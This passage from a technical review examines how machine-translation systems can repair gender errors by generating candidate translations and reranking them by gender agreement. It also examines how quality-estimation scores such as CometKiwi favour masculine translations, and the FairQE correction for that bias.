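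The best result for each language comes from combining constrained search, a beam of twenty and reranking. With inferred cues, this combination removes 54% of the baseline's errors in German, 30% in Spanish and 29% in Hebrew. It also narrows ΔG, the gap between men and women, from 18.6 to −2.6 in German, from 38.4 to 10.9 in Spanish and from 21.1 to 6.2 in Hebrew.

Inferred cues reduce accuracy more when the pool is large. In the constrained lists, they lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 points with a beam of four and by 2.4 to 2.8 points with a beam of twenty. This is consistent with a larger pool giving a misread cue more chances to cause errors.

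Even with oracle cues, about a third of the Spanish and Hebrew sentences still count as wrong. The pool probably contains no correct candidate for some of them, and for others the tools that locate the person's word and read its gender may have failed. The published scores don't separate these two causes, so it is unclear how much improving the pool further would help.

The researchers also widened the constrained beam in steps of four. Accuracy rose most between four and eight candidates and rose little after twelve. A beam of eight to twelve therefore seems sensible for this kind of system.

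BLEU on general test sets hardly changed. It was 42.6 for German, 27.8 for Spanish and 23.8 for Hebrew with inferred cues, constrained search and a beam of twenty, compared with 42.7, 27.5 and 23.8 for the baseline. Reranking would rarely change much in ordinary text, so these scores are weak evidence about the quality of the sentences it did change.

### Asking a language model for variants

A developer can prompt a language model directly for the missing gender. In *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), the prompt contains a few examples, each with a gender-neutral English sentence and its masculine and feminine translations. The model then produces both translations for a new sentence. It was competitive with NLLB, a dedicated translation system, on translation quality and gender bias. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*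 (2024) uses a simpler prompt, requesting an Italian translation from ChatGPT with "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender".

This approach could help most where p is close to zero, because a model that almost never writes "la meccanica" by chance may still write it when prompted to. If a sentence mentions two people, however, the prompt should specify all four combinations of genders, or the pool may lack the right one.

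Savi and colleagues instead put the source cue into the prompt. For sentences with an explicit cue, they state whether the person is male or female and ask the model to keep this recoverable in Hindi. For sentences with several people, they ask the model to work out who the pronoun refers to before translating. If the program has misread the cue, the first prompt is likely to produce only candidates with the same wrong gender. Asking for both genders is safer because, if the cue is later corrected, the existing candidates can be reranked without generating new ones.

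Prompting alone does not reliably repair gender errors. For Sarvam, a translation system for Indian languages, the strongest instruction to preserve gender lowered accuracy on sentences with explicit gender cues from 16.0% to 14.6%. The output still needs checking, so prompting is best treated as a way to generate candidates for reranking.

Another kind of prompt asks the model to revise its own work. *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared independent samples with a sequence of translations made by repeatedly asking the model, "Please translate again for a better version." In small pools, the sequence produced fewer duplicates and better translations. It also worked at very low temperatures, where independent samples become nearly identical. But after 30 rounds, human judges found the best translations from the sequence more fluent but less accurate than the best independent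 samples. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source sentence loses influence as the conversation grows. Automatic scores improved when the model saw only its first and most recent translations.

They did not measure gender, and a model given its previous answer may keep "der Arzt" and improve only the rest of the sentence. A request that mentions gender would probably work better.

### Borrowing from a second system

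Some candidates can come from a system other than the one being repaired. To repair Sarvam's translations, Savi and colleagues pooled the original output with five candidates from GPT-4o-mini. This method can repair a system that returns only one translation per sentence and offers no control over its search.

A second system can also help when the first one always makes the same mistake, because the second system's errors may fall on different sentences. In Farinhas and colleagues' terms, the candidates become less dependent. The benefit is smaller if both systems learned from similar text and share a masculine default. Before repair, Sarvam and GPT-4o-mini both kept fewer than one in six explicit cues on the Hindi test, so much of the improvement must have come from the special prompts and the reranking.

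Borrowing could also make the translation of a long document inconsistent. Whenever the reranker picks a borrowed candidate, the user gets the second system's whole sentence, including its style and terminology.

### How many candidates to generate

Most research on the number of candidates is about general translation quality. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 candidates with five language models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and chose the best using an automatic quality score. For the well-resourced languages, scores from neural evaluation models kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, while BLEU peaked at about 16 to 32 and then fell slightly. Human ratings of English-to-Japanese translations supported the neural scores. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 45.7 with one candidate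 to 62.2 with 1,024, but the largest model scored 69.4 with one.

If there is enough memory, running a larger model is usually a better use of computing power than generating a huge pool of candidates. The 14-billion-parameter model was an exception. With about eight candidates, it matched the largest model's single translation on several scores while using slightly less computation and about a quarter of the memory.

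Adding candidates can make the chosen translation worse, because a larger pool gives a flawed scoring method more chances to pick a bad one. For Icelandic, where the models were weak, Tan and colleagues found that many of the selected translations mixed in words from other languages, even though the quality scores rose as the pool grew.

The number of candidates needed also differs greatly between sentences. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, drew 1,024 candidates for each of 960 English sentences. For one of their models, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of their possible improvement by 128 candidates, while the others were still improving. The model's uncertainty during its first translation predicted fairly well how much a sentence would gain from reranking (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43), but hardly at all how many candidates the sentence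 would need (0.00 to 0.08).

It is easier to decide how many candidates to generate during generation than beforehand. Chen and colleagues developed QUIT, which generates candidates in batches of eight, up to 512, and stops once the best quality score has settled. In their recommended setting, it checks after every 64 candidates and stops if the best score has changed by no more than 0.001 over those 64. When the final translation was chosen by quality score, QUIT was 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast as always generating 512 candidates, with little loss on most other measures. It doesn't transfer directly to beam search, which develops its candidates together and cannot simply add eight more to an existing list.

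QUIT would be a poor stopping rule for gender repair, since the best quality score can stop improving at a fluent masculine translation before the first feminine one appears. A gender reranker can instead stop as soon as a candidate agrees with the cue. With p = 0.2 and a limit of 20 samples, this takes about five samples on average and has the same 99% coverage as always drawing 20. With p = 0.02, it takes about 17 on average and still fails for two thirds of sentences. If no candidate agrees after 20 samples, the program could switch to constrained search or an explicit prompt.

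The first candidate with the right gender may not be a good translation in other respects, so it might be worth generating a few more and choosing among those with the right gender. In most text, only a minority of sentences would need the extra computation, because sentences without a gender cue don't need a pool of candidates.

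## Scoring candidates for gender agreement and choosing one

To score the candidates, a program finds the word for each person in every candidate, reads its gender and compares it with the gender recorded for that person. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) devised this check in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* to measure bias on WinoMT, the test set they created. Saunders and colleagues use it to choose among candidate translations.

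### Finding the translated word

Most studies of gender in machine translation align words with fast_align, a 2013 tool that learns from sentence pairs which words tend to translate each other. Stanovsky and colleagues trained it on the machine translations they were checking, so they needed no human-labelled word alignments.

Newer aligners use a neural network that represents each word in context as a list of numbers. OmniAlign, for example, compares every source word with every target word, turns the similarities into probabilities in both directions, and keeps a link only if both probabilities pass a threshold. *OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates aligners by alignment error rate, which counts both missing and false links and is zero for a perfect alignment. On German–English text, the rate was 27.0% for fast_align, 11.0% for OmniAlign and 7.8% for the best tool, which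 needs separate training for each language pair. A reranker needs only the links for people, which may be easier to find than average, but replacing fast_align still looks like a simple improvement.

Hindi is much harder to align with English than German is. In *OTTAWA* (2024), a study of aligners for detecting translation errors, four methods had error rates of 17% to 19% on German–English and 39% to 44% on English–Hindi. The Hindi checker of Savi and colleagues searches the whole translation for signs of gender instead of using alignment. In a sentence about two people, it may therefore find a sign that belongs to the other person.

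Long inputs also cause errors. When Yang and colleagues joined five Chinese–English samples into one text, the error rate of the most accurate tool rose from 4.8% to 22.8%. OmniAlign's rate rose only from 8.5% to 12.6% with fifty samples joined. Aligning one sentence at a time is safer with most aligners.

An example from Saunders and colleagues shows how a bad alignment link can lead to a worse translation. In "The teacher explained the situation to the chief and felt understood by her," the chief is a woman, but all four candidates from the ordinary beam search make the chief masculine. The reranker should have kept the top candidate, which has "dem Chef" ("the boss"). It chose the second, which is also masculine and has a worse noun, "dem Obersten", closer to "colonel". The researchers suspect a poor alignment. The next word in that candidate is "die", the feminine article of "Situation",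 so a link that was off by one word would explain why the candidate wrongly scored a point for feminine agreement.

### Reading its gender

A morphological analyser uses a dictionary, word endings or both to work out a word's grammatical properties, including its gender. Saunders and colleagues use spaCy for Spanish and DEMorphy for German. "Ärztin" is easy to analyse because the ending "-in" marks a woman.

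Many nouns have the same form for both genders. Spanish "estudiante" ("student") can refer to a man or a woman, and only the article in "el estudiante" or "la estudiante" shows which. Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, therefore analyses the article together with the noun. The gender can still be unclear. Stanovsky and colleagues note that the shortened French and Italian article "l'" is the same for both genders, and that the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker look identical without vowel marks. Spanish "sastre" ("tailor") and French "soldat" ("soldier") have no feminine form.

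Adjectives can supply the missing evidence. *WMT24 Test Suite* (2024), a test of gender in translated dialogue, looks up each adjective in dictionaries and uses its ending only if the lookup fails. The dictionaries handle irregular adjectives, and the fallback handles words that no dictionary contains. For example, an Icelandic translation system apparently invented "víktur" for "victorious", and the word has a masculine ending.

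Articles and pronouns can also be ambiguous about gender. German "die" is both the feminine and the plural article. One candidate from Saunders and colleagues' constrained search changes "den Fahrer" ("the driver", masculine) to "die Fahrer", which a German reader would take as "the drivers". A program that treats every "die" as feminine would reward this candidate even though it is plural. "Der" is masculine in "der Arzt" but feminine in "mit der Ärztin" ("with the doctor"), so the program has to check case and number too. *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (2023) adds that "ihr" can mean "her" or "their".

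In Hindi, the verb can mislead a program about the subject's gender. In many past-tense sentences the subject takes the marker "ne" (the ergative construction), and the verb agrees with the object. "Usne project pura kiya" can mean "he completed the project" or "she completed the project", and its verb is masculine because "project" is masculine. Savi and colleagues give a translation about a male clerk that uses the feminine word "pariyojana" for "project", so the verb is feminine. A program that inferred the clerk's gender from the verb would label him a woman. Hindi also uses plural forms to show respect for one person, and the respectful pronoun "unhonne" is the same for men and women.

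Savi and colleagues' checker deals with this in stages:

1. Take the expected gender from the English.
2. Look in the Hindi for words such as "mahila" ("woman") and "purush" ("man"), then for gendered names, kinship terms and job titles.
3. Look for singular verbs and adjectives with gendered endings.
4. Check for "ne" and for respectful plurals, which can hide the subject's gender.
5. Label the cue as preserved, wrong-gender or erased, and ask a language model if the rules do not settle the matter.

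On 100 examples that two people had labelled, the checker matched their labels 83.8% of the time. When it found no recoverable gender, it matched them 93.9% of the time.

Even a correct reading of the grammar may not show whom the writer means. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023), a study of stereotypes in Slavic languages, points out that a Slovak woman may call herself "vedec", the masculine word for a scientist, even though the feminine "vedkyňa" exists. A reranker would treat "vedec" as an error, although some women would consider it correct.

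### How reliable the check is

Stanovsky and colleagues had two native speakers label each of 100 translations for every system and language. The automatic check matched their labels 87% of the time on average, while the speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time. In the 2023 coreference study, average agreement was above 90% in a similar comparison of 750 pronoun translations.

Lists of known word forms can improve the gender check. In *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020) found that alignment and analysis alone left the gender unknown in 10% to 15% of Czech and Polish examples. When they added lists of the common translations of each WinoMT job in every grammatical case, the unknown share fell to between 1% and 2%. It was about 13% in Russian, for which they made no list. With the lists, the check agreed with human labels 96.3%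 of the time in Czech and 98.8% in Polish.

The lists also let Kocmi and colleagues handle Polish job titles that have no common feminine form. Polish speakers can put "pani" ("Mrs") before the masculine noun, which the researchers accept as feminine. A program that checked only the noun would label the phrase masculine. But such lists are practical only for a limited set of jobs, and general text contains far more words for people.

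For DeepL's translations from German into Italian, Kappl reports an accuracy of 61.9% when words whose gender could not be determined count as errors, and 81.2% when they are excluded. Kappl attributes these words mainly to errors by the word aligner, fast_align. A reranker would not select a candidate whose gender it cannot determine, which matters only if that candidate was correct.

Misreading a masculine candidate as feminine is worse, because the reranker picks the candidate with the highest score. Suppose that each of 20 masculine candidates has a 2% chance of being misread. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The misread candidate would then tie with any feminine one and could be chosen if the model gave it a higher probability. Real candidates share much of their wording, so their errors tend to occur together and the true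 risk is probably lower.

### Counting agreeing words

Saunders and colleagues choose among candidates with a simple rule, which they call Algorithm 1:

1. Give every candidate a score of zero.
2. Find the words in the candidate that align with the person in the source.
3. Add one point for each of these words whose gender matches the cue.
4. Keep only the candidates with the highest score.
5. Output the one with the highest log-likelihood.

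The words need not be nouns. In the sentence about Calderon, the researchers also treated "who", "had" and "led" as words for the politician, although only "who" shows gender in German.

Because the rule counts words, "la médica" earns two points in Spanish and the ungrammatical "la médico" earns one. That order is right, but the rule can also reward a translation for marking gender twice. Savi and colleagues give two Hindi versions of "She recently became an engineer". Both contain the feminine verb "bani" ("became"), and one also has an unnecessary "mahila". If the program counts both words, the clumsier version wins by two points to one, however improbable it is. Scoring the share of gendered words that agree would tie these two versions and still rank "la médica" above "la médico".

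### A weighted sum

The Source-Aware Reranker, one of the two methods of Savi and colleagues, gives each candidate a single score:

S = 0.35·Q + 1.0·G − 0.35·E

Q estimates the quality of the translation, G rewards it for preserving the gender cue, and E penalises ergative and respectful constructions that tend to erase gender. The reranker selects the candidate with the highest score S.

Q is a crude measure here. It depends on the length of the translation relative to the source, on repeated words, and on the share of basic Latin characters, since these suggest untranslated English in a Hindi translation. It can catch a broken translation but can't distinguish natural from awkward Hindi. A learned quality score could, but such scores often favour masculine translations.

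Their other method, the Phenomenon-Aware Reranker, compares each candidate with fixed lists of male and female Hindi words instead of computing such a sum. It applies a stricter threshold to sentences with several clauses.

### Three candidates under both rules

This example uses the sentence "She completed the project" and three invented Hindi candidates with invented scores. It assumes that Q, G and E all run from 0 to 1, and that G is 1 if the candidate preserves the cue and 0 otherwise. Savi and colleagues do not state these ranges, so the example holds only under that assumption.

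| Candidate | Meaning | Log-likelihood | Agreeing words | Q | G | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Usne project pura kiya | He or she completed the project | −2.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | −0.035 |
| B: Vah project pura kar chuka hai | He has completed the project | −4.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.315 |
| C: Us mahila ne project pura kiya | That woman completed the project | −6.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.860 |

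Without reranking, the system outputs A, the most probable candidate. The counting rule selects C, because "mahila" is the only word that agrees with "she". The weighted sum also selects C, despite C's lower quality and the penalty for "ne".

Under these assumptions, a candidate that preserves the cue always scores higher than one that does not. It gains 1.0 from G and loses at most 0.70, with 0.35 lost if its quality is 0 and the other candidate's is 1, and another 0.35 if only it incurs the penalty. Its score is therefore at least 0.30 higher, so the sum gives gender priority, as the counting rule does.

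The two rules can still differ when several candidates preserve the cue. Suppose the pool also contained "Vah project pura kar chuki hai" ("She has completed the project"), with a quality of 0.9. The verb form "chuki" is feminine and there is no "ne", so S is 1.315 and this candidate beats C. If the counting rule includes verbs, both candidates have one agreeing word, so the more probable one wins.

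If the weight on G falls below 0.70, gender no longer always takes priority. In the table, C loses to B once the weight is below 0.455. The penalty for "ne" accounts for 0.35 of that threshold, and the difference in quality accounts for the other 0.105. With a weight of 0.4, C scores 0.26 and B still scores 0.315, so B is chosen and the user reads that a man completed the project.

Without B in the pool, only quality would separate A from C, since both incur the penalty. A would then win if the weight on G were below 0.105. More generally, when two candidates have the same penalty, quality can override gender only if the weight on G is below 0.35.

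Other ranges would change these limits. If Q ran from 1 to 5, quality alone could shift the score by 1.4 and override gender even with the published weights. Giving half marks for partial preservation would also remove the guarantee. A developer who wants gender to come first should rescale every term or use the counting rule, which doesn't depend on these choices.

The weights can also vary from sentence to sentence. *FairQE* combines an ordinary quality score with a score from a language model that has checked the gender. The weight on the second score is B / (1 + B), where B grows with the measured bias of the ordinary score. For a sentence with an explicit cue, B is five times the amount by which the ordinary score favours the wrong gender. An amount of 0.02 gives the language model's score a weight of 9%, and 0.2 gives it a weight of 50%. This makes sense for rating translations, but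 a reranker that must follow an explicit cue probably needs to give gender a fixed priority.

### When no candidate agrees

If no candidate in a beam-search list agrees with the cue, the counting rule normally keeps the system's usual translation, so nothing is lost.

The weighted sum can do harm here. If the pool contains only A and B, the counting rule keeps A, which leaves out the woman's gender, but the weighted sum selects B, which refers to her as a man. This happens because G is zero for both candidates, while E penalises only A, for erasing the cue. Setting G to −1 for a contradiction would lower B's score to −0.685, and A would be selected instead.

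The counting rule has a similar gap, since a candidate with the wrong gender and one with no readable gender both score zero. A better rule would rank agreement first, unreadable or erased gender second, and contradiction last. A noun with only one form for both genders should never count as a contradiction. Kocmi and colleagues mark such nouns as correct, including the Czech "vedoucí" ("supervisor").

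If constrained search and an explicit prompt also fail to produce a candidate that agrees, the program could flag the sentence for a human translator.

### A minimum quality

Neither rule has a minimum quality. The counting rule will output a very bad translation if it is the only one that agrees. In the Calderon example, the four candidates have these log-likelihoods:

| Candidate | Gender of "who" | Log-likelihood |
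|---|---|---|
| 1 | masculine | −12.3 |
| 2 | feminine | −14.6 |
| 3 | masculine | −24.3 |
| 4 | feminine | −26.5 |

The reranker chose the second candidate, which is about a tenth as probable as the first according to the model. If that candidate had been missing, the rule would have chosen the fourth, which is about 1.5 million times less probable than the first and contains "Wahlern", which is not a German word.

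A developer could reject every candidate whose log-likelihood is more than, say, 5 below the highest. That would allow the second candidate and block the fourth. But a strict limit brings back the bias the reranker is meant to correct, since the model often gives a correct feminine form a low probability. If it gives "la meccanica" a thousandth of the probability of "il meccanico", the gap is 6.9 and a limit of 5 would block the repair. Log-likelihood also falls with every added word, so the limit is more likely to reject versions that add "mahila".

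It is probably safer to use the limit only to catch broken text, and to set it using sentences whose correct translation goes against the stereotype. Comparing each candidate with the same translation in the other gender would be better still, because the difference in probability would show how much of a candidate's low probability is due to gender.

### Sentences with several people

Saunders and colleagues describe their rule for one person but note that it can handle several. The simplest extension is to add up the points for everyone with a known gender. For "The lawyer called her brother, a nurse," a candidate with "die Anwältin" for the lawyer and "einen Krankenpfleger" for the nurse gets both genders right and scores four points.

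The total can hide an error when no candidate is fully correct. A person with three gendered words counts for more than a person with one, so a candidate may win by getting the first person right and the second wrong. *FairQE* avoids this by passing a translation only if it satisfies every explicit gender cue in the sentence. However, a reranker that used only this test would reject a candidate that fixes one of two errors. A reasonable compromise is to rank candidates by the number of people they get right and use log-likelihood only to break ties.

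The agreement score doesn't account for people without a gender cue. When only the broker's gender is known, "Die Maklerin rief den Kunden an" and "Die Maklerin rief die Klientin an" get the same score, although the second also makes the client a woman. Log-likelihood is usually higher for the candidate that gives the client the more common gender. To change as little as possible, the program could instead choose the candidate that gives the client the same gender as the system's usual translation.

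### Forms beyond masculine and feminine

The counting rule only has to recognise the right form, so a developer can add forms that are neither masculine nor feminine. In the placeholder test by Saunders and colleagues, for example, "der Mitarbeiter" ("the employee", masculine) became "DEFNOM MitarbeiterNEND". A later step could replace "DEFNOM" with a new article such as "dier" and "NEND" with an ending such as "_in".

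The researchers added these patterns to the program that detects gender. They put each edited translation in a list with 20 masculine candidates and gave it the list's average log-likelihood. The reranker found the edited translation in 92% of cases.

No other candidate in the list had placeholders, so a single point should have been enough to win, whatever the log-likelihood. The remaining 8% were therefore probably failures to align the words or recognise the pattern. The placeholders were also unusually easy to recognise because they look like nothing else in German.

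Real neutral forms are harder to recognize. A rule-based tagger for gender-inclusive German from IDS Mannheim, a research institute for the German language, leaves out the new pronoun forms "dem", "deren" and "denen" because they look the same as ordinary German words. It also does not yet cover adjectives that mark the inclusive form with an asterisk, such as "begeisterte*n" ("enthusiastic"). A reranker with the same gaps would give no points for these words, even when the translation uses them correctly.

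## Quality scores that favour masculine translations

The selection rules described so far judge fluency by log-likelihood or by simple checks on length and repetition. A learned quality score should be a better guide, because its developers train it to match human ratings of translations. But most such scores tend to rate a feminine translation slightly below an otherwise identical masculine one. A reranker that relies on one may therefore choose "der Arzt" even when the pool contains a good translation with "die Ärztin".

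### What the score measures

Quality estimation (QE) rates a translation against its source sentence, without a human reference translation. CometKiwi, a widely used family of QE models, scores translations from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A pretrained language model turns the two sentences into lists of numbers, and a final layer turns those into the score. Another approach is to ask a general-purpose language model to rate the translation from 0 to 100.

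Picking the candidate with the highest QE score is a form of quality-aware decoding, which means using quality scores to choose a translation. The biases of CometKiwi 22, the 2022 version, still matter because Garcia Gilabert and colleagues were using it for this purpose in October 2026.

### Errors when the source makes gender explicit

The main evidence of bias comes from *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 QE scores on translations from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. One of the English sentences is "In her thirties, Tymoshenko has worked as a practicing economist and academic." Human translators had written a feminine and a masculine version of each translation that differed only in the gendered words, so any difference in score must come from those words.

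The researchers counted an error whenever the version with the wrong gender scored at least as high as the correct one. They divided the error rate for women by the error rate for men, so a ratio above 1 means a higher error rate for women. The table gives averages over the eight languages.

| QE score | Error rate | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 9% | 1.18 |
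| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 |
| xCOMET XXL | 8% | 1.32 |
| MetricX 23 L | 31% | 1.25 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 |

CometKiwi 23 XXL has the lowest error rate and is the only score with fewer errors for women than for men. The last four rows show language models prompted for a rating. They tend to give round numbers such as 85, 90 or 95, which produces many ties. When the gender cue was in the preceding sentence, GPT-4o gave both versions the same score in 38% of cases and Mistral 7B did so in 85%. A tie favours neither version, so it doesn't help a reranker find the right translation.

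The ratio varies widely between languages, which the averages don't show. CometKiwi 22's ratio is 2.5 in German and 0.68 in Hindi, where it makes more errors for men than for women. The German ratio is probably based on only a few sentences, since CometKiwi 22 makes very few errors there.

Reranking deals with machine translations rather than human ones, so Zaranis and colleagues repeated the test with output from Google Translate. They kept only pairs in which both genders were correct and the two translations were of similar quality. Error rates rose by two or three percentage points. CometKiwi 23 XXL's ratio rose from 0.87 to 1.62, which seems to remove its main advantage. But most of that rise comes from French and Arabic, which have ratios of 4 and 3. The other six languages average 0.99. CometKiwi 23 XXL is still the most accurate of the tested scores, but it would be risky to assume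 that it treats men and women equally.

QE models make more gender errors when the cue is in an earlier sentence. They usually process one sentence at a time, so the researchers added the preceding sentence to the source and its machine translation to the candidate. CometKiwi 22 then made errors for 10% of men and 28% of women, and xCOMET XL for 9% and 37%. With a source like "The engineer completed the project. Later, she received an award," a reranker may have the right cue, but a QE score may not reflect it.

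A real candidate pool is also harder than these tests because its candidates differ in wording as well as gender. Suppose 18 of 20 candidates are masculine and two are feminine, and differences in wording spread the scores with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores follow a normal curve, the best of the 18 will on average score about 0.04 higher than the best of the two, because there are more of them. Unless the correct gender raises the QE score by about that much, a masculine candidate will usually rank first even when the feminine is correct. An error rate of 11% on matched pairs could become much higher in a pool with so few feminine candidates.

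### What happened when QE chose the translation

Zaranis and colleagues also used QE for reranking, but only on sentences that did not indicate the person's gender. The language model TowerInstruct translated these sentences into six of the eight languages. The researchers compared its greedy translation, which takes the most probable word at each step, with the highest-scoring of 50 sampled translations.

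The bias measure counts the words in a translation that appear in only the feminine reference and subtracts those that appear in only the masculine one. The quality measure is COMET-22, which compares a translation with a human reference.

| Method | Feminine minus masculine matches | Quality against feminine reference | Quality against masculine reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | −45.67 | 86.73 | 88.45 |
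| Reranking with CometKiwi 22 | −46.84 | 87.66 | 89.39 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL | −43.47 | 87.46 | 89.11 |

Reranking improved measured quality by 0.7 to 0.9 points. CometKiwi 22 widened the gender gap by 1.17, or about 3% of its original size, and CometKiwi 23 XXL narrowed it by 2.20, or about 5%. The researchers conclude that a biased QE score can amplify gender bias. The wider gap with CometKiwi 22 fits that conclusion, but both shifts are small compared with the original gap and were published without margins of error.

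On matched pairs with ambiguous sources, CometKiwi 23 XXL favoured masculine translations more strongly than CometKiwi 22 did, yet reranking with it narrowed the gap. So a score's bias on matched pairs doesn't reliably predict its effect when reranking a pool of varied translations.

Both genders were correct for every sentence in this experiment, so a smaller gap means more balance but not more accuracy, and the results do not measure the repair of explicit gender errors. The pools were also ordinary samples, most of them presumably masculine. Gender-constrained search adds feminine alternatives, which would give a biased score more opportunities to determine the gender of the chosen translation.

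### Correcting the score with FairQE

*FairQE* tries to correct a QE score instead of replacing it. It uses GPT-4.1-mini for the first two steps and for one of the two ratings in the third:

1. **Detect cues.** The language model looks for gender cues in the source. If it finds nothing relevant, the ordinary QE score stands.
2. **Write variants.** It changes the gendered words and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. For an ambiguous source, it writes the other possible genders, including a neutral version where one sounds natural. For an explicit source, it checks whether the translation has the right gender and writes a version with the other gender for comparison.
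3. **Score twice.** An ordinary QE model, such as CometKiwi 22, scores the translation and its variants. The language model also rates the translation, with instructions to ignore gender if the source is ambiguous and to penalise a mismatch if it is explicit.
4. **Mix the scores.** The more biased the ordinary score appears, the more weight the language model's rating receives.

The language model's rating has the weight w = 5b / (1 + 5b), where b is the measured bias, and the ordinary score has the remaining weight, 1 − w. For a source with an explicit cue, b is the amount by which the ordinary score favours the wrong gender, or zero if it favours the right one. For an ambiguous source, b is the gap between the versions' highest and lowest scores.

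(If a sentence has both kinds of cue, B is five times the sum of the two biases.)

Suppose the source says the doctor is a woman, and the ordinary score is 0.70 for the correct feminine translation and 0.80 for the masculine one (all scores here are invented). The bias is 0.10, so B is 0.5 and w is one third. If the language model rates the feminine version 0.95 and the masculine one 0.65, their final scores are 0.783 and 0.750, and the correct translation ranks first. If it rates the masculine version 0.80 instead, that version's final score is also 0.80, and it still ranks first.

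Both versions have the same b, and w / (1 − w) equals 5b. The correct version therefore ranks higher only if the language model rates it more than 1/5, or 20 points out of 100, above the wrong one, regardless of the size of the original bias. This threshold exceeds the prompt's standard deductions of 15 points for a critical error and 5 for a major one, although the language model may also adjust the total. A multiplier of 10 would lower the threshold to 10 points.

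An advantage of the method is that it preserves a correct ranking when the ordinary score already favours the right gender. The bias is then zero, so the language model has no weight, provided it has identified the cue and written the variants correctly.

### Hindi

*FairQE* reports how often each method scored the translation with the correct gender higher than the one with the wrong gender. All the source sentences had explicit gender cues.

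| Method | Hindi | German | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 55.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| FairQE with CometKiwi 22 | 74.0% | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| MetricX 24 L | 74.0% | 97.6% | 34.1% |
| FairQE with MetricX 24 L | 79.1% | 98.2% | 56.0% |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 73.1% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| MetricX 24 XL | 78.9% | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with an error-marking prompt | 72.0% | 94.0% | 88.5% |

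CometKiwi 22 is almost perfect in German but little better than chance in Hindi, so its main fault in Hindi is that it is barely sensitive to gender. A developer who had checked it only in German would not have seen this problem. If its Hindi error rate was similar in the eight-language test, Hindi alone accounts for about half of the 11% average, and the other seven languages average about 6%.

Adding *FairQE* raises CometKiwi 22's Hindi accuracy from 55.3% to 74.0%, which removes about 42% of its errors. However, MetricX 24 XL reaches 78.9% on its own, so switching QE models helps more in this case and needs no language model. The right choice also depends on the language, since MetricX 24 L is fairly good in Hindi but worse than chance in Arabic.

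The extra language-model calls cost about a tenth of a US cent per translation on general German text, or about two cents for a pool of 20 candidates. Sentences with gender cues would cost more because they go through every step. The researchers designed the method to evaluate translations and tested it mainly on pairs, so its performance as a reranker is unknown.

### Filtering by gender first

A reranker can keep the QE score from affecting the choice of gender without correcting the score itself. It first keeps only the candidates that agree best with the gender cue in the source, then outputs the one with the highest QE score. Saunders and colleagues use the same rule, but break ties by log-likelihood instead of QE.

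Suppose the doctor is a woman and the pool contains three translations with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Agrees with the cue | QE score |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, with "der Arzt" | no | 0.86 |
| Fluent, with "die Ärztin" | yes | 0.84 |
| Clumsy, with "die Ärztin" | yes | 0.77 |

QE alone selects "der Arzt". With the filter, QE compares only the second and third candidates and selects the fluent feminine one. Lowering the score of every feminine translation by another 0.10 would not change this result, because both remaining candidates would lose the same amount.

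The argument is sound when the cue and the gender check are right, but the combination is untested. Saunders and colleagues broke ties by log-likelihood, and Savi and colleagues added gender and a crude quality measure together in one score. The filter also makes the result depend more on the gender check, which is a serious limitation in Hindi because gender is harder to check automatically there.

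The gender filter has to come before any minimum QE score, or the minimum can remove the feminine candidates. For gender-ambiguous sentences translated into Italian, Zaranis and colleagues found that a minimum of 0.8 from CometKiwi 23 XXL kept 75% of masculine translations but only 63% of feminine ones. The harm should be smaller when the gender cue is explicit, because correct feminine translations of those sentences scored on average only 0.3% lower than correct masculine ones with CometKiwi 22, and 0.3% higher with CometKiwi 23 XXL. But a high minimum applied after the filter could still reject the only candidate with the right gender.

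It is also unclear how much QE would improve fluency among the remaining candidates. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had people rate translations from Gemini 1.0 Pro in six language pairs. Choosing among 128 samples with a single learned metric, including QE metrics, did not generally beat greedy decoding. Fluency tended to improve in the well-resourced languages, but accuracy fell in most language pairs. Scores on automatic metrics still improved, even on metrics that had not been used to choose the translations.

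The best method in that study ranked the candidates by many metrics and picked the one with the best average rank. It beat greedy decoding, but it also relied on comparing candidates with each other. A reranker could average several QE scores in a similar way after the gender filter. Breaking ties by log-likelihood takes less compute, and it isn't clear that a single QE score would do better.

### Where the filter fails

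When the source is ambiguous, all candidates pass the filter, so the QE score determines the gender. Even a small average bias can have a large effect, because the highest-scoring candidate is selected however narrow the margin. *FairQE* reports that, for Spanish, CometKiwi 22 gives feminine translations 98.3% of the masculine score on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. If these ratios follow a normal curve, the masculine version scores higher about 69% of the time. With the correction, the average rises to 99.5% and this falls to about 56%.

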